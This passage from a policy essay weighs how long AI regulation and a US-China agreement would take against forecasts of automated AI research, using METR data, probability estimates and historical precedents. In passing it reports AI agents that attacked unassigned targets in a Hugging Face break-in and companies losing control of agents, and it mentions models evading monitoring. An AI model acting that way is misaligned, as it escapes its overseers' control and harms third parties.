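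Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could complete. If a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, even a perfect AI could not complete much more than 80% of them. Naam's comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less.

If Naam is right about the size of the gap, and real-work horizons also double every 3.6 months, they would make up a factor of nine in less than a year and a factor of 133 in about 25 months. That delay would be short compared with the 20 years between the forecasts. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay could be far longer, but four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

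In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already conceded in August that time horizons were a weak basis for forecasting. They didn't know what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI was already speeding up the engineers.

### Anthropic's acceleration and Google's steady pace

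METR made a similar estimate at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They measured progress with a combined score from many tests, most of which had clear goals and checkable results. The models' score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 points a year. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9.

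METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI Futures brought its forecast forward because this estimate put AI's contribution about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of a very rapid takeoff. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's other numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been only about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised that figure to roughly 75%.

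Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released.

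By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two companies may be at different stages or measuring different things. An internal score can also rise steadily while AI does more of the work, if the remaining problems are getting harder.

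Even if the acceleration at Anthropic is real, it might not keep growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but he is less sure that a rapid rise to superintelligence would follow. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and extra AI workers can't create it. A twofold speed-up shows that this limit hadn't yet stopped progress, but it could still constrain it later.

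I put more weight on 2027 or 2028 for automated AI research than on the 2040s, but the evidence for 2027 in particular is thin.

### Which date matters for regulation?

Most forecasts are about AGI, but its arrival is a poor deadline for regulators. People will disagree about when it has arrived, and a model can be dangerous long before it matches people at everything. Three other events matter more, and they can happen in any order.

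The earliest deadline is probably the first model that could cause a catastrophe. A licensing law can stop the release of such a model only if it takes effect beforehand. A model could meet the FRONTIER bill's definition of a catastrophic risk with a single skill. The Mythos shutdown and the Hugging Face break-in suggest that time may already have run out for hacking skills. The timetable for biological weapons could be different, and few of the forecasts above address either hacking or biological weapons.

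Automated AI research could make the later stages of rule-making much harder. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to write a test and AI research is moving four times as fast as before. By the time the test is ready, AI will have advanced as much as it used to in six years. The automated researchers would also be working inside the company, so a law that covered only public release would miss them. The SAFE draft would require tests before internal use to address this problem, and those tests would have to be in place before the research is automated.

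The last event is when rules can no longer be enforced. For a treaty based on counting chips, its timing depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, in about two and a half years a developer could use 10^24 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today. A 90-day training run would then need too few chips for inspectors to find from the air. If efficiency only tripled each year, reaching that point would take a little over four years. After that, a treaty could still control the newest and largest models, but not models as capable as those of 2026.

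For domestic licensing, the most useful of these dates is when AI research becomes automated, meaning that AI can do nearly all of it without people. This milestone is fairly clearly defined, several groups have forecast it, and a regulator who isn't ready by then may find it very hard to catch up. Available time therefore means the time from December 2026 until that date. Forecasts of AGI are a rough substitute where nobody has forecast automated AI research directly.

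### Three available times

Two years, four years and 20 years cover most of the views above.

| Available time | Ends in | Who might plan on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | December 2028 | People who believe Legg, the AI Futures Project or OpenAI's own schedule, or the early end of Hassabis's range |
| 4 years | December 2030 | People who think the companies are broadly right but will be late |
| 20 years | December 2046 | People who expect AI research to need the same broad abilities as the hardest professions, and who accept the superforecasters' median |

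If AI Futures is right, a government has at most 13 months, so two years isn't the worst case. A government would have two years only if events came almost a year later than AI Futures predicts.

Four years leaves room for more to go wrong. What Hassabis forecasts could arrive a year late, or the length of tasks AI can complete could return to doubling every seven months and reach a year in mid-2030. A fixed gap as large as the one Naam describes would also put year-long tasks in real research near the end of 2030 if it closed at METR's pace. Christiano's three years of high risk would end more than a year before this deadline.

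The 20-year figure needs the most care, because its panel wasn't asked about AI research. Someone could agree with the panel's median of 2047 and still expect AI research to be automated in 2028, with the work of lawyers, managers and teachers following two decades later. To plan on 20 years, a government has to believe that automating AI research would do little to speed up AI progress, or that judgement will remain hard for AI long after coding and mathematics have become easy. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's findings at Anthropic.

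## Do the lead times fit within the available time?

A four-year negotiation would usually miss a two-year deadline and nearly always meet a 20-year one. The length of the negotiation and the time available are both uncertain, so an agreement could still arrive in time if the talks went faster or AI progressed more slowly than expected. The calculation below estimates how likely that is. It starts with an agreement between the United States and China, because Guest gave both a central estimate and a range for it.

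### Turning two guesses into a chance

Guest expected an agreement to take about four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. The upper limit is further from the middle than the lower one because each differs from it by a factor of two. The lognormal distribution suits durations like this. It is the familiar bell curve, drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the duration instead of adding to it. The duration can't be negative, and it is as likely to be under half the median as over double it. (The median is the value with even odds on either side.)

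A number called the spread sets the width of the curve. It is the standard deviation of the duration's natural logarithm, written ln. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. With a median of four years and a spread of 0.42, the limits are therefore

4 × e^(−1.645 × 0.42) ≈ 2 years and 4 × e^(1.645 × 0.42) ≈ 8 years,

which reproduces Guest's interval.

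The spread of 0.8 for available time is an assumption. With a median of four years, it gives a 90% interval of about one to 15 years.

The agreement is in time if its lead time turns out shorter than the available time. If the two are independent, the gap between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, so

chance of finishing in time = Φ[(ln A − ln L) / √(s_A² + s_L²)].

A and L are the median available time and median lead time, and s_A and s_L are their spreads. Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The denominator is √(0.8² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.90. With two years available, the fraction is (ln 2 − ln 4) / 0.90 ≈ −0.77, and Φ(−0.77) is about 22%.

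The table repeats the calculation for other lead times, with the same spreads. All the percentages are illustrative, because they follow from assumed inputs.

| Median lead time | What it could represent | 2 years available | 4 years available | 20 years available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A short code of practice, or a rule under existing powers | 78% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 2 years | A law like the SAFE AI Act, up to its application date | 50% | 78% | 99% |
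| 4 years | A signed agreement between the United States and China | 22% | 50% | 96% |
| 6 years | The same agreement, plus two years to set up monitoring | 11% | 33% | 91% |

Only the ratio of the medians matters in this formula, so halving the lead time helps as much as doubling the available time. Either would raise the chance of an agreement from 22% to 50%.

A domestic licensing regime with detailed tests would probably take about as long as a treaty, so the four-year row roughly fits it too. The standards under a SAFE Act passed in mid-2027 would probably be ready in 2030 or 2031.

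The results also depend on the assumed spread. A spread of 0.4 would lower the chance of a four-year agreement meeting a two-year deadline from 22% to 12%, and a spread of 1.2 would raise it to 29%. People who are very sure that AI research will be automated in two years should therefore expect lower chances than the table shows.

Someone who can't decide between the three available times could average them. With 40% on two years, 40% on four and 20% on 20, the chance is

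0.4 × 22% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 96% ≈ 48%.

But two-fifths of that total comes from the 20-year case, where governments have the least need to hurry, so the average is a poor guide to how governments would do in the shorter cases that worry people.

### Will serious talks begin?

The calculation so far assumes that governments are trying to reach an agreement. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%. Multiplying by that gives about 9% with two years available, 20% with four years and 38% with 20 years.

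In the 20-year case, the main obstacle is that the governments may not want an agreement. The 38% estimate may be too low, because the governments could try again if the first attempt failed. Two independent attempts with a 40% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one became serious. With two years available, there would hardly be time for a second attempt.

Guest's 40% estimate is also conditional on widespread alarm and a strong campaign, so the figures should be even lower for anyone who doubts either. The figures in the table's domestic rows should be similarly reduced to account for the chance that Congress passes nothing.

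### Starting both clocks at the same event

Lead time and available time can be compared fairly only if both start from the same event. Guest's four years start at the risk awareness moments, while the available times here start in December 2026. The calculation therefore assumes that those moments have already happened. They probably haven't in Washington, judging by President Trump's November remarks against strong regulation.

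If they come in December 2027, the agreement's median lead time, counted from today, is five years, with a 90% interval of three to nine years. Ignoring the possibility that talks never start, the chance that the agreement arrives in time falls from 22% to 14% with two years available, from 50% to 39% with four, and from 96% to 94% with 20.

### What 18 months of delay could mean

The SAFE draft would delay most of its measures for 18 months after enactment. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons, which METR measures by how long its tasks take skilled people, were doubling every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, 18 months contain

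18 / 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

The longest tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate would grow 32-fold in length between the bill becoming law and the measures starting. A 32-fold rise from the 27 hours measured in November 2026 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

But Congress won't pass SAFE this month. By July 2027, the horizon would have doubled twice, to roughly 110 hours. Legislators voting then would be thinking of models that can do about three weeks of work, but when the evaluators arrived in January 2029, they would be examining models that can do well over a year and a half of work.

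The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time 10% longer or shorter, the rise over 18 months would be between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimated human times were consistently too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis couldn't test.

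The trend may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If growth returned to threefold a year, horizons would rise about fivefold during SAFE's delay.

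A 32-fold rise in time horizon also doesn't make a model 32 times as capable or as dangerous. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. A small improvement in a score might mean a large change in what a model can do, or almost none. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would learn little from a 32-fold rise measured mostly on software tasks, and would have to test for that risk directly.

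The calculation is still a useful warning for whoever drafts the standards. METR has already had to switch to harder tasks. A government that wrote one fixed set of tests in 2027 could well find them too easy by 2029, so the law should let the regulator replace tests without restarting the rulemaking.

### How accidents and races change both durations

Lead time and available time are related, although the formula treats them as independent. Fast AI progress leaves less time, but it may also cause an early accident that frightens legislators into acting sooner. If the United States and China race, however, AI arrives sooner and an agreement is harder to reach.

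The formula can allow for this with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the two durations tend to be short together or long together. The quantity under the square root becomes

s_A² + s_L² − 2 × r × s_A × s_L.

With two years available and a four-year lead time, a correlation of 0.5 between the two lowers the chance of an agreement in time from 22% to 16%. Legislators then tend to move faster when AI progress is faster, but the typical lead time is still twice the available time, so if both shrink together the agreement is still late. A correlation of −0.5 raises the chance to 26%, because a quick negotiation is then more likely to coincide with slow AI progress.

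These changes are fairly small because the medians stay the same. A large accident or an open race would probably move the medians. If an accident cut the median lead time from four years to two and left the available time at two years, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 22% to 50%. If a race cut the available time to one year and stretched the lead time to six, the chance would fall to about 2%.

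An accident helps only if it comes early and people can recover from it. One that happens three months before AI research becomes automated leaves no time to pass even a hurried law. Governments may also respond to an accident by speeding up their own AI programmes, particularly if they blame a rival for it.

Section 5 of *The Tragedy of Productivity* explains why a race could start even if all the competitors feared its result. A company can take the lead by speeding up if its rivals hold back, and it has to speed up to avoid falling behind if they don't. On this account, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by speeding up even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

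The paper doesn't claim to have proved that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. It cites other researchers who think a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure the others would. If the problem is trust, reliable verification might be enough to get them to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by cheating, so negotiators would also have to agree on penalties, which would probably take longer.

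The available time also depends partly on policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. If governments could carry out such a plan, they would have far more time to build licensing and inspections. But the two countries would have to negotiate the agreement first, and if that took four years, the plan couldn't slow development until then. An earlier slowdown would have to come from companies, from one government acting alone or from a quick informal deal.

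### Arms control usually came after the weapons

According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, governments agreed to the main chemical and nuclear treaties after seeing the weapons used. A first agreement on AI may not have that advantage. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, ten years after armies first used them on a large scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, 78 years after that first large-scale use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

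Rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to be in place before it happened. The paper therefore measures available time from the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability to its deployment, and conjectures that this is shorter than the decades that past negotiators had. Anthropic, for example, was selling a public version of Mythos about two months after announcing the model's hacking ability. The public version had extra safeguards, so two months may understate the time before anyone could use the full capability.

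One exception to this pattern is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed in 1995, before any army had used them regularly. But few generals wanted those lasers very much, whereas frontier AI is valuable to both armies and companies. The paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and concludes that AI is harder to control on most of them. One reason is prestige, since a government gains respect by giving up chemical weapons but may look weak if it holds back on AI. These are one author's judgements, but they suggest that four years could be optimistic for an agreement made before a disaster.

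AI can also cause smaller harms before a catastrophe. Governments can already study the break-in at Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications. Legislators can learn from these incidents how companies lose control of an AI agent, though probably not how to stop a much more capable one.

### Rules that take effect before the full regime

A government can stop some dangerous models without a complete licensing regime. After the June export controls, Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

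The probability table gives a rough way to value such partial rules. Suppose a simple rule takes one year to set up and would prevent half as many disasters as a full regime that takes four years. Multiplying each measure's chance of arriving in time by its effectiveness gives these results.

| Available time | Half-effective rule in 1 year | Fully effective regime in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 22% |
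| 4 years | 47% | 50% |
| 20 years | 50% | 96% |

With two years available, the simple rule is better if it is more than 28% as effective as the full regime (22 / 78). With 20 years, it would be a bad substitute. Governments can pass the simple rule first and keep working on the rest. The danger is that they settle for the simple rule and delay the rest. After its first drug-licensing law, the United States waited 24 years to require positive approval of new medicines.

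Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects AI institutions to grow by increments like these. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he suggests that a government first require companies to notify it of a large training run, then to carry out a risk assessment, and eventually to get its approval. A register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An international agency could begin by checking whether developers had published the safety plans they promised, and start inspecting data centres much later.

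Belfield's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he notes agreed its model terms for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If governments founded an AI agency today and it took as long, it would agree its inspection terms in late 2039, which is early enough in the 20-year case but about nine years late in the four-year case.

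He wrote in September 2024 that policymakers didn't have to commit to an international agency or a chip agreement any time soon. He expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, which would have let regulators focus on a few large releases. Developers now release important models every few months. His early steps still look sensible, but regulators would need to take them much faster than the nuclear agency did.

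### Would slow adoption leave more room?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, early adoption, and the later period when people and organisations adapt. A model might draft contracts perfectly in a laboratory, but a law firm would still have to buy a product, check it with its insurers and reorganise its work around it. If AI does harm mainly through wide use, governments have most of those decades to respond, and the 20-year column of the probability table would be the right one to use.

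This argument works for some laws. A government worried about job losses can watch firms adopt AI and adjust its policy as it learns more. But a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws on harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

The argument that slow adoption of AI leaves more time works less well for attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. One criminal group with a capable hacking model could shut down a hospital before most hospitals had decided whether to buy AI software. For this kind of harm, the available time ends when the first attacker gets such a model.

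Harm could also begin inside the company that builds the model. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company develops superintelligence before most of the economy has adapted to earlier systems, and asks whether AGI can be developed in an "ivory tower". Slow adoption will give regulators more time if AI has to learn from years of use in real workplaces, because development will slow too. It will give them very little if AI can improve mainly by writing code and running experiments inside the company.

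In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Both therefore expect today's slow effects on employment, so those effects can't show which group is right about later systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, also accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, because the United States shouldn't slow its defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks.

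To deal with attackers, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience rather than slow adoption. They want governments to invest in making society better able to withstand attacks from any source, for example by paying people who find software flaws, helping hospitals and power companies test their own systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting the most advanced models gains only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading would then require ever stricter controls, up to licensing every capable model.

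If restrictions gain only months, a licensing regime that takes four years to build doesn't seem worth building to protect against hackers. It could still be worth building to stop a company from losing control of its own most advanced model, because that risk depends less on when others catch up. A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

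Building resilience takes time too. Kapoor and Narayanan say it would require new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and admit that the US government has a poor record on all three. Nobody has measured how long it would take to secure several thousand American hospitals against AI-assisted attacks. A programme would have to find their weaknesses, pay for repairs and train staff, and many hospitals still run old equipment that they can't quickly replace. The work could easily take longer than two years, though each hospital would be safer as soon as its repairs were finished.

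## What has made governments move faster, and could it work for AI?

On the estimates above, an agreement between the United States and China has about a 22% chance of meeting a two-year deadline, and a shorter lead time would raise that chance. Governments have sometimes put binding limits on a technology or a weapon within weeks, usually by using money, legal powers, draft texts or inspectors they already had. People remember these cases because they were fast, so we can't use them to estimate how often such speed is possible.

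### Conditions on research grants

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The group feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, 16 months after the meeting.

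NIH could act without a new law because it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its funding. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, though most chose to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered companies, but passed none.

Grants would do little for AI, since investors and customers pay for most frontier models. But governments have other things that developers want, such as contracts, land for data centres and quick permits for power plants. A defence ministry could buy AI only from developers that let outside evaluators test their models before internal use, and it could start as soon as it rewrote its contracts. A developer with enough private customers could turn the contract down, though, so this would work best on companies that were already fairly willing to allow testing.

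The biologists also had less to lose from a year's delay than AI companies do, because a laboratory waiting for the guidelines might miss a discovery, while an AI company might lose its investors.

### Powers already in law

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published rules restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Exporters needed a licence, and officials would refuse most applications. The last of the main restrictions took effect two weeks later, on 21 October. The department could ask for public comments after publishing the rules because Congress had exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure. It also had a licensing office that had handled export applications for decades.

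Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the A800, that stayed just under the limit on how fast chips could exchange data. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023, a year after the first export rules. Officials who write a rule quickly and in secret can't ask many engineers how a company might get around it.

The administration used the same trade powers to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Those powers probably can't do everything a licensing law would. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, found that the US government's existing authorities over frontier models could not supply a full licensing regime. Export controls apply when a model, or access to it, goes to a foreign country or person, so they give officials no obvious way to make an American company test a model before its American staff use it. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean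 War, let President Biden demand reports on large training runs, but that is a much weaker power than being able to refuse permission.

Existing powers are therefore most useful in the months or years before a licensing law takes effect. The Commerce Department could use them to stop a foreign release while Congress is still debating domestic tests.

### Emergency powers and a draft in the drawer

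Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, during a run on the banks. Two days later he closed them all, citing a wartime law from 1917. On 9 March Congress received a bill, passed it and sent it to him to sign. It confirmed the closure and let the Treasury license banks in the Federal Reserve System to reopen. The first reopened on 13 March, a week after the closure.

Congress could act in a day partly because officials of the outgoing Hoover administration had already worked on a draft. The Treasury could issue licences within a week because government examiners had been inspecting these banks for years and it had files on them, though some were out of date.

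In an AI emergency, legislators could pass the MONITOR, SAFE or FRONTIER bill in days if they were frightened enough, because staff have already drafted and revised all three. SAFE would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers long before its other measures applied. But officials who had to decide which models could come back online would know little about most of them. The most useful preparation is probably to place examiners in the companies beforehand, because officials would need several years of experience that an emergency law couldn't give them.

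Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee found that Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency was still legally in force, 40 years after the banks had reopened. An expiry date in an AI emergency law would at least make Congress vote again to keep the powers.

### A narrow deal between a few countries

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests in October 1958. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because seismologists couldn't always tell them from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

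In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text on 25 July. They could work from a draft that the United States and Britain had proposed unsuccessfully the previous August. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, 12 weeks after the talks opened.

Guest allows about four years from the risk awareness moments to a signed AI agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have been such a moment for nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than ten months later. But they had already spent more than four years learning what the others would accept, which American and Chinese officials haven't done for AI.

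The nuclear test ban negotiators succeeded by dropping the part that needed inspectors. Each country could detect tests in the air, in space or under water with its own instruments. An AI agreement on this model would cover only what countries can detect using satellites and electricity records, perhaps by banning new data centres above some very large size. The United States and China could sign such an agreement without letting inspectors into their buildings.

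A treaty that only limited the size of training runs would leave a lot out. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the partial test ban treaty than before it, by testing underground. A developer could likewise spread its training across several smaller sites, or learn to get the same result from fewer chips. A size limit would also do nothing about dangerous models that companies train in their existing data centres. The test ban did reduce radioactive fallout, which had been one of the public's main complaints. A similarly narrow AI treaty would need an achievable aim, such as slowing the growth of the largest training runs.

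### Inspectors already on the payroll

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States then threatened air strikes on Syria. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The first inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later, on 1 October. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared left the country on 23 June 2014.

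The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had been inspecting stockpiles for 16 years by then, so it had procedures in place and could send trained people and equipment as soon as the politicians agreed. The threat of air strikes also helped.

The inspections started quickly but may have been incomplete, because the inspectors mostly worked from Syria's own list. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack, in April 2017, so either the list had left some out or Syria had made more.

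No comparable inspectorate exists for AI. The closest equivalents are the national testing institutes and private evaluators such as METR, and none of them has a legal right to enter a data centre in another country. Governments could create a small permanent team before they agree on any limits, and let it practise on data centres whose owners volunteer. The team might never get a treaty to enforce, but if it did, it could save years, as the OPCW's inspectors did.

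### Acting before ratification

Governments can also agree to follow a treaty before it legally binds them, as Syria did for a month with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The countries that had negotiated tariff cuts signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade on 30 October 1947. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. They meant this to be temporary, but it lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

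Leaders can act without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither country could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises.

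The quickest route to any understanding between Washington and Beijing is for one president to order a limit and ask the other to match it. George H. W. Bush could go first in cutting nuclear weapons in 1991 because the Cold War was ending and his generals had little further use for many of them. An American president who limited AI training before China did would give up something the country badly wants.

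| Case | Starting event | First binding limit or working check | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 16 months | A funding agency |
| Chip export controls | Publication, 7 October 2022 | Last main restrictions apply, 21 October | 2 weeks | A statute and a licensing office |
| Bank closures | Roosevelt's proclamation, 6 March 1933 | First licensed reopenings, 13 March | 1 week | Emergency powers, a draft and examiners |
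| Test ban | Start of Moscow talks, 15 July 1963 | Entry into force, 10 October | 12 weeks | A draft and national detection equipment |
| Syria | Agreement between Washington and Moscow, 14 September 2013 | First inspectors arrive, 1 October | 17 days | An inspectorate |
| Trade agreement | Signature, 30 October 1947 | Provisional application, 1 January 1948 | 2 months | A completed negotiation |

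The times in the table don't include the years spent building what the last column lists. For AI, draft bills and some of the legal powers already exist, but examiners and inspectors are scarce. Governments could start training them now, without waiting for a law or a treaty.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

The other way to make the lead times fit is to lengthen the available time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over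 computers across the whole internet.

Pacing, as he uses the word, would not stop training. Companies would take enough time over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps. Each developer first gives evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but offered few details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

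Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. The extra time would also help negotiators. Under the formula from the previous section, an agreement that takes four years has a 22% chance of arriving in time if the median available time is two years, 38% if it is three, and 50% if it is four.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen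 to a company that broke it.

### What would the limit measure?

OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next word or part of a word. Its loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p),

where N is the number of predictions and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8. It is as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. A lower number means a better model.

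In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do rests on this ability to predict. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they show competitors where it stands. Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as a measure, because it reflects gains from more efficient training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, but is not sure it is exactly the right measure for pacing.

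Four days after Altman and Brockman's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

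A developer could also cheat. By changing how it trains, it could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. They might then jump ahead when the limit loosened.

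Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These seem closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to define, so agreeing on them would take longer.

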